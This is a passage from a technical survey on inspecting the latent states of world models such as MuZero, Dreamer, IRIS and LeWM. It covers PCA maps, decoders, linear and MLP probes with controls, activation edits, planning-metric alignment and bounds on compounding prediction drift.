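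The theorem doesn't cover a MuZero agent trained on Breakout. The agent isn't myopic, but it pursues a single score and can't be given other goals. The same is true of Dreamer when it trains on one task. Even if an agent did qualify, the theorem would imply that the knowledge is in its policy, not in its dynamics function. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* raises the possibility that, in agents trained on a task, the policy and value networks contain predictive information that makes up for errors in the explicit latent model.

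## Looking at MuZero's latent states: maps, decoders and unrolled trajectories

Neither MuZero's loss nor the theory of value equivalence determines how far apart unrolled and encoded states are in a trained agent, or what those states contain. Researchers first studied these questions by plotting latent states as points on a map, or by training a decoder to turn them back into images of the game.

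### A map of MountainCar

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) published the first maps in *Visualizing MuZero Models*. They trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the top of a hill. The car's whole state is two numbers, position and velocity, and the encoder receives both. The agents searched with 11 simulations per move and unrolled the dynamics function for three steps in training. In the main example, the latent state has four numbers.

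De Vries and colleagues reduced the four dimensions to three with *principal component analysis* (PCA) so that they could plot them. PCA finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The map shows the first three directions and omits the fourth.

They encoded states from the whole range of positions and velocities and plotted the results at several stages of training. At the start, all the points lie in nearly the same place, and the agent chooses its actions almost at random. The points spread out as training continues, and near the end the grid of positions and velocities appears as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and squeezed in others. The encoder has therefore kept most of the true state, although the loss has no term that rewards this directly. This would be more surprising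 on Atari, where the encoder has to work out positions and velocities from images, than it is here, where the encoder receives them as input.

The stretching follows the value function, with low-value states towards one side of the map and high-value states towards the other. These states are often neighbours on the original grid, but the encoder separates them. For example, a car just fast enough to reach the top is next to one on the grid that falls slightly short and has to roll back for another attempt.

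De Vries and colleagues suggest that the map looks this way because MuZero groups states that are *dynamically close*, meaning that the car can get from one to the other in a few steps. But they point out that MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so dynamically close states have similar values anyway. MuZero trains on values directly, and that alone could produce this map. A task with two distant goals of equal value would be a better test, because states near the two goals would have the same value but be many steps apart.

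### Why the latent states crowd at 0 and 1

Part of the map's shape comes from a detail of MuZero's design. MuZero rescales every latent state that the encoder or the dynamics function produces, so that its entries have the same range as the numbers that represent the action:

$$z_{\text{scaled}}=\frac{z-\min(z)}{\max(z)-\min(z)}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the entries of that one vector. For example, (2, −1, 0.5, 1) becomes (1, 0, 0.5, 0.67). The smallest entry always becomes 0 and the largest 1, so only two of the four numbers can vary freely. De Vries and colleagues plotted how often each value occurs and found a bulge at 0 and another at 1 in all four dimensions.

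Any of the four entries can be the smallest and any of the other three the largest, so every latent state lies on one of 12 flat pieces that meet at their edges. The rescaling fixes two of the four numbers, which leaves just enough dimensions to represent MountainCar's two-dimensional state. Some of the folds in the map may therefore come from the rescaling rather than from anything MuZero learned about the car. On Atari, where a latent state has thousands of numbers, fixing two of them makes almost no difference.

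### Two trajectories for one episode

For their main finding, de Vries and colleagues traced a single successful episode in two ways. They plotted the encoded states, $z_0^0, z_1^0, z_2^0, \dots$, and the states unrolled from the first one under the same actions, $z_0^0, z_0^1, z_0^2, \dots$. The two traces would coincide in a faithful model, but in MuZero they separated, and the unrolled trace ran through a completely different region of the map. The same thing happened in repeated experiments, including some with latent states of eight numbers.

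PCA projection can bring two points closer together but never move them farther apart, so the gap between the traces is at least as large in the full latent space as it is on the map. Overlap on the map is weaker evidence than separation, because points that overlap there may still differ in the dimension that PCA dropped. When de Vries and colleagues trained agents with an extra loss to tie the dynamics to real observations, the traces stayed much closer together on the map, but they may be farther apart in the full latent space.

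MuZero's prediction function could learn to make correct predictions from both regions, so the gap doesn't by itself make the unrolled states wrong. De Vries and colleagues object that this wastes training, because what the network learns about a situation in one region may not carry over to the other.

They also tested how well the agents could act from their unrolled states. They "blindfolded" the agents, letting them see the real state only once every so many steps and making them rely on their own unrolled states in between. All the agents still solved MountainCar when they saw the real state every 10 steps, a gap more than three times as long as the unrolls in training. With longer gaps, performance fell for every agent except one trained with the extra loss. That agent coped with gaps of up to 200 steps, the length of the longest episode.

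So the separate region does contain information that the agent can use. It is less clear how much, because the results come from a single run and MountainCar is a relatively easy task for an agent that gets no new observations. The agent can get the car up the hill by always pushing in the direction the car is already moving, so an unrolled state that preserves little more than that direction could be enough.

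### A decoder for five games

A three-dimensional map works for a four-number latent state, but de Vries and colleagues thought it would make no sense for an Atari game. Guei, Ju and colleagues therefore used a decoder in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024, revised 2025). They trained a separate MuZero agent for each of five games: Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) on a 15 by 15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

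Their decoder d has the encoder's layers in reverse order and trains together with the rest of the agent. Its loss covers the encoded state and all five unrolled states that follow it in training:

$$L_d=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\ell^{d}\big(o_{t+k},\,d(z_t^k)\big)$$

Guei and colleagues added this to MuZero's usual loss with a weight of 1 for the board games and 25 for Atari, where the images are harder to reproduce. The Atari agents also had a *consistency loss*, which rewards agreement between unrolled and encoded states. The board-game agents did not. (Guei and colleagues chose these settings after comparing several in Go and Breakout.)

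For comparison, they trained a second agent on each game with the decoder's weight set to zero. The board-game results are Elo ratings from 200 games between the two agents, with the second agent's rating fixed at 1,000. The Atari results are average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
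| Breakout (points) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (points) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (points) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The Elo differences correspond to winning about 62% of the games in Go and 57% in Gomoku. The decoder did not consistently weaken play, and Guei and colleagues conclude that it has no significant effect overall. With one comparison per game, it is hard to know whether the 21% gain in Ms. Pacman came from the decoder or from chance. These agents are much smaller than DeepMind's and considerably weaker, at least in Breakout, where the original MuZero averaged 864 points. Guei and colleagues have released the five models with their decoders, so others can inspect them.

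### What the decoded frames contain

Guei and colleagues decoded latent states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps of unrolling. Next to each picture they put the real observation from the same moment and the picture decoded from that moment's encoded state, so readers can tell where a detail was lost. If the detail is already missing from the picture of the encoded state, the dynamics function did not lose it.

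In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stay accurate for a few steps but are blurry by step 20. Even without unrolling, the Gomoku boards have a few blurred stones in the wrong places, which Guei and colleagues attribute to the larger board. The Atari images get worse faster, especially for small and moving objects. The ball in Pong, Ms. Pacman and the ghosts, the scores, and parts of Breakout's paddle and bricks all tend to blur.

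The ball in Breakout is missing even from pictures decoded from encoded states. Yet an agent that averages 359 points must return the ball many times, so its latent state almost certainly contains some information about where the ball is. The decoder probably omits the ball because leaving out something so small barely changes an error averaged over the whole image. An object's absence from a decoded frame is therefore weak evidence that the latent state lacks it. Since the Atari decoder reproduces only the current frame, even a perfect picture wouldn't show whether the latent state contains the ball's velocity.

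All these pictures come from positions like those the finished agent plays. Guei and colleagues also decoded positions from the start of training, when the agent played very differently, and the pictures were worse in all five games. Wrong, blurry stones appeared on the boards, and some of Breakout's bricks, the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong blurred or vanished. These pictures also involved no unrolling, so the encoder's or decoder's accuracy depends partly on how familiar the position is.

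To follow whole games, Guei and colleagues applied PCA to the decoded observations, not to the latent states. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded trajectory stays close to the real one even when the dynamics function has run without correction since the first move. In the Atari games, only states unrolled for five steps stay close. They suggest that this is because training unrolls only five steps, but the board-game agents were trained the same way, so this can't be the full explanation.

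A Gomoku game typically lasts 30 to 40 moves, while the Atari episodes last hundreds of steps, so unrolling from the start is a much harder test on Atari. A Gomoku move also determines exactly which point on the board will change, whereas a joystick command in Ms. Pacman doesn't determine where the ghosts go. Guei and colleagues emphasise visual complexity, which differs between the games too. Five games are too few to tell these explanations apart.

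The PCA plots also can't show whether the latent states represent small objects correctly. PCA keeps whatever varies most, which may not be what matters most to the agent. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a network that learned to detect one simple and one complex feature of its input perfectly. The simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the network's last hidden layer, and the complex one for about 5%. The main principal components sorted the inputs clearly by the simple feature and showed almost nothing of the complex one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, adds that PCA's directions must be at right angles, while the features a network uses often overlap.

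In Breakout, for example, the decoded trajectory lies close to the real one on the PCA plot after five steps of unrolling, although the decoder can't reproduce the ball. Trajectories can therefore match closely on such a plot even when the object the whole game depends on has been lost. De Vries and colleagues' map is less prone to this problem because it drops only one of four dimensions.

### Errors over a whole game

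Guei and colleagues also measured the errors at every step of 500 games from the beginning of training and 500 from the end, both for states unrolled from five steps earlier and for states unrolled from the start of the game. Most of the measurements compare what the agent computes from an unrolled state with what it computes from the encoded state at the same step, so they test whether the two states lead to the same predictions even when they differ.

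| Compared quantities | Measure | Patterns besides the general rise |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded and real observations | Mean squared error | Rises less in board games than on Atari |
| Unrolled and encoded latent states | Cosine similarity | Agreement in Go can improve later in the game |
| Action probabilities | Cross-entropy | Error in Breakout can fall as the game goes on |
| Values | Mean squared error | Zigzags in Go and Gomoku; regular spikes in Pong |
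| Predicted and real rewards (Atari only) | Mean squared error | Regular spikes in Pong |

The zigzags, which also appear in the latent states and action probabilities, mean that the model predicts the first player's moves better than the second player's. Pong's spikes occur because points arrive at regular intervals and the model predicts them at slightly the wrong time. In Breakout, the error may fall simply because the agent becomes surer of its actions later in the game, even if the model's predictions don't improve. This is possible because the cross-entropy between two identical sets of probabilities is lower when they are more concentrated on one action.

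The latent-state measurements extend de Vries and colleagues' finding to larger games. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Between unrolled and encoded states, it stays at around 0.57 in Go (an angle of about 55 degrees) and is roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in the Atari games. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how similar the latent states of two unrelated positions are. Still, the Go agent's unrolled and encoded states clearly differ, and both decode to nearly the right board for many moves. This is better evidence than the blindfold test provides that two regions of latent space can hold the same facts about a game.

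In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors stop growing after about 100 steps. Guei and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may keep its errors from increasing indefinitely. But the error would also level off if the model had completely lost track of the ghosts and predicted a typical screen. It would then stay at the average difference between a typical screen and a real one, however long the rollout continued. In the PCA plots, long Atari rollouts no longer follow the real game, which fits this less favourable explanation.

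MuZero's search averages many values, so errors in individual states may matter less if they cancel out. To estimate this effect, Guei and colleagues averaged the values of 15 or 30 successive unrolled states and compared the result with the same average from encoded states. In Go, the averages were much more accurate than single values, because the model overestimates some states and underestimates others. The error in Gomoku followed a similar trend but settled at around 0.2. Averaging made no difference in Pong, where the errors stay small but tend to go in the same direction. All these averages cover states reached by moves the agent actually made. A search also averages over moves the agent will reject, and those errors may not cancel in the same way.

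In *Valdi*, Lindenberg and Chitta (2026) tested whether imagined states are valued too highly or too low, which a squared error doesn't show. They studied two agents similar to TD-MPC2 in a car-racing game, and subtracted the value of each imagined state from the value of the encoded state that the agent reached at that moment. For the agent with an ordinary deterministic dynamics function, the average difference went from −0.62 after one step to −3.65 after five, so the imagined states were valued too highly and the gap grew. Some of this gap may not come from errors in the model, because the agent makes a new plan at every step and so didn't always take the actions it had imagined.

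### Training a decoder changes the agent

Guei and colleagues trained their decoder along with the agent, so it also shaped the latent states they wanted to inspect. In their comparison, adding the decoder did little harm to playing strength, but this doesn't show that the latent states stayed the same, because two agents can play equally well while keeping very different information.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) compared the two situations in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained one MuZero agent together with a decoder. They gave another a decoder but blocked its learning signal from reaching the agent, so the decoder could read the latent states without affecting them. Both agents played Chaser and Climber, both from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels.

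In Chaser, the agent with the jointly trained decoder could predict the character's position several steps ahead. The ordinary MuZero agent had precise information about the character only in the encoded state, and its unrolled states no longer gave the position accurately. Across all 16 Procgen games, training with the decoder also raised the average score on new levels from 0.50 to 0.57, where 1 is the maximum. So Guei and colleagues' pictures probably make MuZero's latent states look better than they are, and an ordinary agent's unrolled states may contain less information about the game than those of their agents.

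The size of this effect is uncertain. Anand and colleagues judged it by eye, from frames of two games. They also gave the jointly trained decoder an extra penalty for its worst pixel, because a decoder trained on the average error over all pixels can ignore the difficult ones. They trained the separate decoder only on the average error, which may have made the ordinary agent look worse than it was.

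Another approach is to train the decoder afterwards, on encoded states only, and then apply it unchanged to predicted ones. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, did this with LeWM, using a decoder that outputs physical quantities such as an object's position. They define the error that the dynamics function adds as

$$E_{\text{excess}}=E_{\text{pred}}-E_{\text{repr}}$$

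where $E_{\text{pred}}$ is the decoder's error on the predicted next state and $E_{\text{repr}}$ is its error on the encoded one. If the encoded state already decodes badly, as with Breakout's ball, that part of the error doesn't count against the dynamics function.

Predicted states may lie where the decoder has never been trained, and it may then misread correct information. Cheung and He checked for this by comparing the excess error with the distance between predicted and encoded states, which can be measured without a decoder. Across 15 versions of a model for a block-pushing task, the averages of the two measures had a correlation of 0.85. For individual predictions the correlation was almost zero (0.012), so a single decoded frame is not a reliable guide to how close the predicted state is to the encoded one.

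This check is reassuring for LeWM's averages, but it may not carry over to MuZero, which, unlike LeWM, isn't trained to make its predicted states match its encoded ones. De Vries and colleagues found MuZero's unrolled states in a different region from its encoded states, where a decoder trained only on encoded states could easily fail. Guei and colleagues avoided that problem by also training their decoder on states unrolled for up to five steps. But their pictures at 10 and 20 steps come from states unrolled further than any the decoder was trained on, so some of the blur there may come from the decoder rather than MuZero's model.

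## Reading environment variables from latent states with probes

The decoders that Guei and colleagues trained could omit Breakout's ball with almost no increase in error. A probe avoids this problem by predicting a single variable, such as the ball's horizontal position, so all of its error comes from that variable. Unlike those decoders, a probe can't change the latent states it reads. But researchers have to decide in advance which variable to look for, and they need its true value in every frame.

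### Training and scoring a probe

To probe a network for the ball's position, a researcher records many frames of play and saves two things for each: the latent state $z$ and the true position $y$, which an Atari game keeps in the console's memory. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the entries of $z$. *Ridge regression* chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot z_i-b)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

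The last term discourages large weights, so the probe is less likely to fit accidents of its training frames. The usual score is R-squared, computed on frames the probe hasn't seen:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

An R² of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse. A high R² can still leave large errors. At 0.85, the typical error is √0.15, or about 39%, of the variable's standard deviation, and at 0.58 it is about 65%. The test frames should come from different episodes than the training frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a probe can do well on near-copies of its training frames.

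A linear probe succeeds only if the variable changes steadily along one direction of the latent space. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), can also combine the latent state's entries in more complicated ways. For example, *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) recounts that a linear probe can read the board from a network trained on moves from the board game Othello if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. With the labels "black" and "white", the answer depends on both whether the piece is "mine" or "theirs" and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine the two correctly.

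A good score from a linear probe shows that the variable is encoded in a simple form that the network's next layer could use directly. A good score from an MLP probe shows only that the latent state contains the information, because the MLP may have done much of the computation needed to extract it.

### What the controls rule out

In the *shuffled-label* control, the researcher pairs each latent state with the ball position from another frame. This destroys the real relationship, so a positive score would point to a mistake in the evaluation. The *random-network* control applies the probe to an untrained network of the same design, which shows how much of the score comes from the network passing its input along. The *raw-pixel* control probes the image directly, which shows whether the variable was easy to read before the network processed it.

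Brodjian and colleagues found cases where these controls change the conclusion. They trained transformers to predict the next frame of Rayworld, a simple world of two moving discs. An MLP probe read the discs' positions and velocities well from the trained network, but its score on an untrained network was within 0.03. The exception was a version in which a disc sometimes vanishes for up to 12 frames, so the network has to remember where it is. In one simplified form of Othello, every game fills the board with the same checkerboard of colours, and probes scored a perfect 1.000 on both trained and untrained networks.

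### Breakout and Pong in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used all three controls on two models that learn to simulate Atari games. IRIS compresses each 64 by 64 image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image in repeated steps. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, took the true values from the console's memory, and probed every layer. These are the best scores for any layer in Breakout:

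| Variable | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, MLP | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The nearly perfect results for the paddle and score are the least informative, because a linear probe can read both straight from the pixels. The ball is a better test, and both models beat every control on it. But the pixel baseline is weaker than it looks, because its probe probably overfitted. A 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and each probe had only 8,000 training frames. The shuffled-label scores of about −0.5 also suggest overfitting, since a probe that had learned nothing would score close to 0. The comparison therefore shows that the models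 make the ball much easier to read, but not that they inferred anything that was hard to see in the image.

In IRIS, a probe for the ball's horizontal position already scores 0.83 on the network that produces the tokens, before the transformer makes any prediction, and only slightly higher, 0.85, on the transformer. Zhang suggests that the first network handles objects' positions and the transformer handles their motion. That is plausible, but a probe for the ball's current position can't test it. A probe for its velocity, or for its position several frames later, would be more informative.

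DIAMOND shows why it helps to use both linear and MLP probes. Its network compresses the image into a narrow middle layer and then expands it again, with side connections that carry detail past the middle. The linear probe's score for the ball's horizontal position peaks at 0.81 in the middle layer and falls to −0.27 in one of the later layers. An MLP probe on that later layer scores 0.91, so the position is still encoded there, but no longer along a single direction.

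Scores are higher in Pong, perhaps because it has no bricks and fewer objects to track. For the ball, the linear probe reaches 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

### Moving the latent state along a probe's direction

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses what the probes found. The weights of a linear probe point in a direction in latent space, $\hat w$, along which the probe's reading rises fastest. Zhang shifted the activations of a middle layer along that direction,

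$$h'=h+\alpha\hat w$$

and measured how much the probabilities of the next tokens changed. Larger shifts changed them more, with correlations of about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion. Pushing a network's activations further in almost any direction tends to change its output more, and Zhang doesn't compare the probe directions with random ones. The measure also captures only how much the output changed, so a shift meant to move the ball to the right would count just as much if it made the bricks flicker instead. At the largest reported shift, the change was about 16 times as big for the paddle as for the ball. Zhang takes this as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle, but the paddle also takes up more of the picture, so moving it may just affect more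 tokens.

Brodjian and colleagues ran the missing test on their own networks, which predict observations but don't control an agent. They edited a latent state to represent a changed world, such as one with a disc in a new place, and compared the network's next prediction with the correct observation for the changed world and for the original one. If $d_{\text{edit}}$ and $d_{\text{orig}}$ are the prediction's distances from those two observations, measured only where they differ, the score is

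$$\text{Edit Index}=\frac{d_{\text{orig}}-d_{\text{edit}}}{d_{\text{orig}}+d_{\text{edit}}}$$

A score of +1 means that the prediction matches the changed world, and −1 that it still matches the original.

In standard Othello, edits along the linear probe's directions scored +0.82, but in the checkerboard version they scored −0.95, even though the probes there were perfect. In standard Rayworld, where the linear probe's R² was 0.87, the best score was −0.10. An edit could make the probe read out the disc's new position exactly without changing the predicted frame.

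The Rayworld network still seems able to represent the disc in its new place. When Brodjian and colleagues trained a second network to produce latent states from disc positions, and replaced the original latent state with its output, the score rose to +0.59. They suggest, with reasoning similar to bisimulation, that a network only has to separate histories that lead to different futures in order to predict well. It may do that by shifting and redrawing recent frames, without forming a separate record of where the discs are. Making the next viewpoint unknown in advance forces the network to keep more information. In a low-resolution Rayworld, this change raised the score of linear-probe edits from +0.21 to +0.55. An agent's future actions are also unknown inputs, so they might have a similar effect, but Brodjian and colleagues didn't test that.

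### Dreamer's latent states during imagination

For Dreamer, the harder test is whether a variable can still be read from the latent state after the model has run forward without new observations. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simple environment called NoisyShape. Each image shows a coloured shape on a random video frame. Two of the four actions move the colour forwards or backwards through a cycle of four. The other two step through a cycle of 12 combinations of four shapes and three sizes. The shape's position changes at random, and the reward is random noise, so the model can't use reward to learn what matters.

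They trained MLP probes on DreamerV3's full latent state (1,536 numbers here) and tested them on encoded states and on states after 15 steps of imagination. The actions determine the colour, shape and size at every step, so the correct values are always known. The table gives accuracy before and after those 15 steps. R2-Dreamer is related to Dreamer but has no image decoder, and StarWM is DreamerV3 with an added attention mechanism meant to keep the background out of the latent state.

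| Model | Colour (chance 25%) | Shape (chance 25%) | Size (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 99.9% → 99.7% | 69.4% → 29.0% | 98.9% → 87.5% |
| R2-Dreamer | 99.4% → 71.4% | 37.9% → 25.4% | 74.5% → 33.3% |
| StarWM | 100% → 100% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 100% → 100% |

Probing only encoded states would have missed most of DreamerV3's problem with shape. Shape is harder to forecast than size because the final shape depends on both the starting shape and the starting size. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from the probes, which could decode imagined states incorrectly if they were trained only on encoded ones. But colour stays almost perfectly readable, so the difference between encoded and imagined states can't disrupt the probes much in general.

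DreamerV3 also kept the shape's position very precisely at encoding, although the position was noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the image decoder, whose training favors whatever fills the most pixels. The background fills about 80% to 98% of each image. On a plain background with a fixed position, DreamerV3 can represent all three attributes perfectly, so the result applies to cluttered scenes without a useful reward and doesn't show a general limit on how long Dreamer can remember a shape.

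*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness on a robot task. The study trained a Dreamer-style model on human demonstrations, with an imitation policy in place of Dreamer's usual actor, and added moving distractors to the images. Linear probes read the state of the robot and objects with an R² of 0.56 for pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), and between 0.46 and 0.79 for three of the five robot-arm tasks (Lift, Can and Square). On Lift, where the arm picks up a cube, the probes read the distractors better (0.81) than the robot and objects (0.46). On PushT, Can and Square, they could barely read the distractors (0.07 or less).

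Probes can't show which of these variables the model relies on. *RolloutFaith* (2026) traces how information moves through a model by editing its activations, letting the rollout continue, and then restoring one component to its unedited value. In DreamerV3, restoring the deterministic memory removes most of the edit's later effect, while restoring the stochastic part of the latent state leaves most of it in place. The memory therefore carries the change forward, so a researcher who probed only the stochastic part could miss information that shapes the rest of the rollout.

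*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) identifies small subnetworks, or circuits, that are enough to store and act on a memory. Some preserved full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Editing the agent through these circuits changed its behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This is much better evidence than a probe score that the agent uses a stored memory, because the edits have to produce a particular behaviour. However, the result concerns what the agent needs for its task, and a circuit that small could support good play while leaving much of the environment's state unrecorded.

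### The lack of probes for MuZero

There seems to be almost no comparable work on MuZero. The maps by de Vries and colleagues don't measure how accurately a probe could read a variable from the latent states. The closest thing to a probe of an ordinary MuZero agent is Anand and colleagues' separately trained decoder, which produced images to judge by eye but no scores. This gap is unfortunate because MuZero's loss does less than Dreamer's to ensure that any particular variable will be readable.

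Part of the reason may be that researchers usually have to rewrite their probing code for each type of world model. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldModelLens, a tool that reads, records and overwrites latent states through one interface. It has adapters for Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and IRIS, among others, but not for MuZero. So far, the full set of analyses has been demonstrated only on an image model that takes no actions. MuZero's encoder and dynamics function should fit the same interface without much difficulty. A useful first experiment would be to train separate probes on MuZero's encoded and unrolled states, since the two can lie in different regions of latent space, and to repeat both on an untrained network.

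### Equal probe scores and unequal planning

A planner could fail even if probes could read every relevant variable from the model's latent states. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on PushT with versions of LeWM, whose planner looks for the predicted latent state closest to the encoded goal. Wang and colleagues trained some versions with extra prediction tasks, then removed the parts added for those tasks before planning, so every version used the same planner. "Inverse-only" was also trained to predict the action that links two successive latent states. DA-LeWM was trained to predict both that action and the next action a demonstrator took towards a goal.

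| Version | Probe R²: state | Probe R²: action | Probe R²: action towards goal | Rank agreement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| Inverse-only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7% |

The probe scores differ by no more than 0.03, while the success rate nearly doubles. The scores do drop when a model fails outright: when Wang and colleagues removed the loss term that prevents collapse, the R² for the state fell to −6.14 and the success rate to 2%. But among the versions that hadn't collapsed, the scores barely predicted which would plan well.

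This happens because a linear probe can rescale the latent space and this planner can't. Suppose a latent state has two entries. The first is the block's distance from its target in centimetres, divided by ten. The second is the pusher's distance in centimetres from its place in the goal image, which hardly matters. The encoded goal is (0, 0). One plan leaves the block 1 cm from its target and the pusher 2 cm from its place, so its latent state is (0.1, 2). Another leaves the block 10 cm away and the pusher exactly in place, so its latent state is (1, 0). A probe recovers the block's distance perfectly by multiplying the first entry by ten. The planner compares the two states' distances from (0, 0), which are about 2 and 1, and chooses the plan that leaves the block 10 cm away.

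Wang and colleagues call what is missing *decision-metric alignment*: the latent distances should put plans in the same order as their real outcomes. They bound how far the two can disagree. If the encoder scales distances between states by a factor of at least μ and at most L, and the model's final prediction is off by at most ε, then

$$\mu\,c_{\text{real}}-\varepsilon\;\le\;c_{\text{latent}}\;\le\;L\,c_{\text{real}}+\varepsilon$$

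where $c_{\text{real}}$ is the true distance from the goal and $c_{\text{latent}}$ the planner's estimate. With perfect predictions and L three times μ, the bound guarantees the right order only if one plan ends more than three times as far from the goal as the other. Better forecasts can't remove that distortion, since it comes from the encoder.

To measure alignment directly, Wang and colleagues drew 64 random action sequences for each of 30 pairs of starts and goals, ran them in both the model and the simulator, and compared the resulting rankings. This is the rank agreement in the table, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Rank agreement improves with the extra training tasks, but it doesn't fully explain the success rates. Inverse-only and DA-LeWM have about the same rank agreement, even though their success rates differ by almost 29 points. As the search narrows to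 its best candidates, rank agreement falls to about zero for every version, including the one that succeeds 92.7% of the time.

The gap also depends on how briefly these models were trained. Each was trained only once, for a single pass through the data, so some of the difference could be luck. With ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, only 2.7 points above the figure Wang and colleagues give for LeWM. The experiment shows that good probe scores don't guarantee good planning, but it doesn't establish how often fully trained models with good probe scores plan poorly.

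*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in a task where LeWM must steer one ball past another that moves by itself. Distances between latent states correlated at 0.40 with differences in the other ball's position, but at almost exactly zero with differences in the position of the ball LeWM had to steer, and planning failed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the encoder didn't capture the steered ball's position. But they measured distances, and the position could still have been readable along a direction in which latent states vary too little to affect those distances. A probe would have shown whether it was.

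MuZero and Dreamer are less exposed to this problem because they score predicted futures with trained reward and value networks rather than by distance from a goal. Like a probe, these networks can amplify an important direction along which latent states vary little. But they have to learn to do this on unrolled states, where the variable may be harder to read than in the encoder's output.

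## Measuring how far predicted latent states drift from real ones

In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured how quickly the latent states predicted by DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM drift from the states encoded from real observations. Some of their agents earned close to the maximum reward even though their models' predictions were nearly worthless 30 steps ahead.

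### How one-step errors compound

Let $d_k$ be the distance between the unrolled state $z_t^k$ and the encoded state $z_{t+k}^0$. The next step can widen this gap in two ways. The dynamics function starts from a slightly wrong latent state, and it would make some error even from the right one. Leaving aside the reward that g also returns,

$$d_{k+1}\;\le\;\lVert g(z_t^k,a)-g(z_{t+k}^0,a)\rVert+\lVert g(z_{t+k}^0,a)-z_{t+k+1}^0\rVert\;\le\;L\,d_k+e$$

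Here e is the largest error the model makes in one step from an encoded state. L is the *growth factor*, the most by which one application of g can stretch the distance between two latent states (mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant). The two states coincide at the start, so $d_1\le e$, $d_2\le e+Le$, and after H steps

$$d_H\;\le\;e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})\;=\;e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

For L = 1 the sum is simply He. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound comes to:

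| Growth factor | 5 steps (MuZero's training) | 15 steps (Dreamer's imagination) | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1.64 |

With a growth factor of 0.9, old errors shrink as new ones are added, and the total stays below 0.1. With a factor of 1.1, the gap after 30 steps can be 164 times the one-step error. The three rows are hard to tell apart at five steps, so we can learn little about drift over a long horizon from a test over a short one.

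Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers random environments. They showed that L can be the growth factor of either the model or the environment, whichever is smaller. An environment in which differences between states shrink, such as a pendulum with heavy friction, therefore limits drift by itself. But their version also requires the one-step error to be small at the unrolled states, which may be unlike anything in the data. The derivation above requires this only at encoded states, where researchers can measure the error.

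A model can avoid compounding errors by never taking its own output as input. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, Song, Wang and Li (2026) train a network that takes the current latent state and a sequence of actions and predicts all the following latent states in one pass. Its later predictions can still be worse than its earlier ones, but the network no longer uses a mistaken prediction for step 3 to predict step 4.

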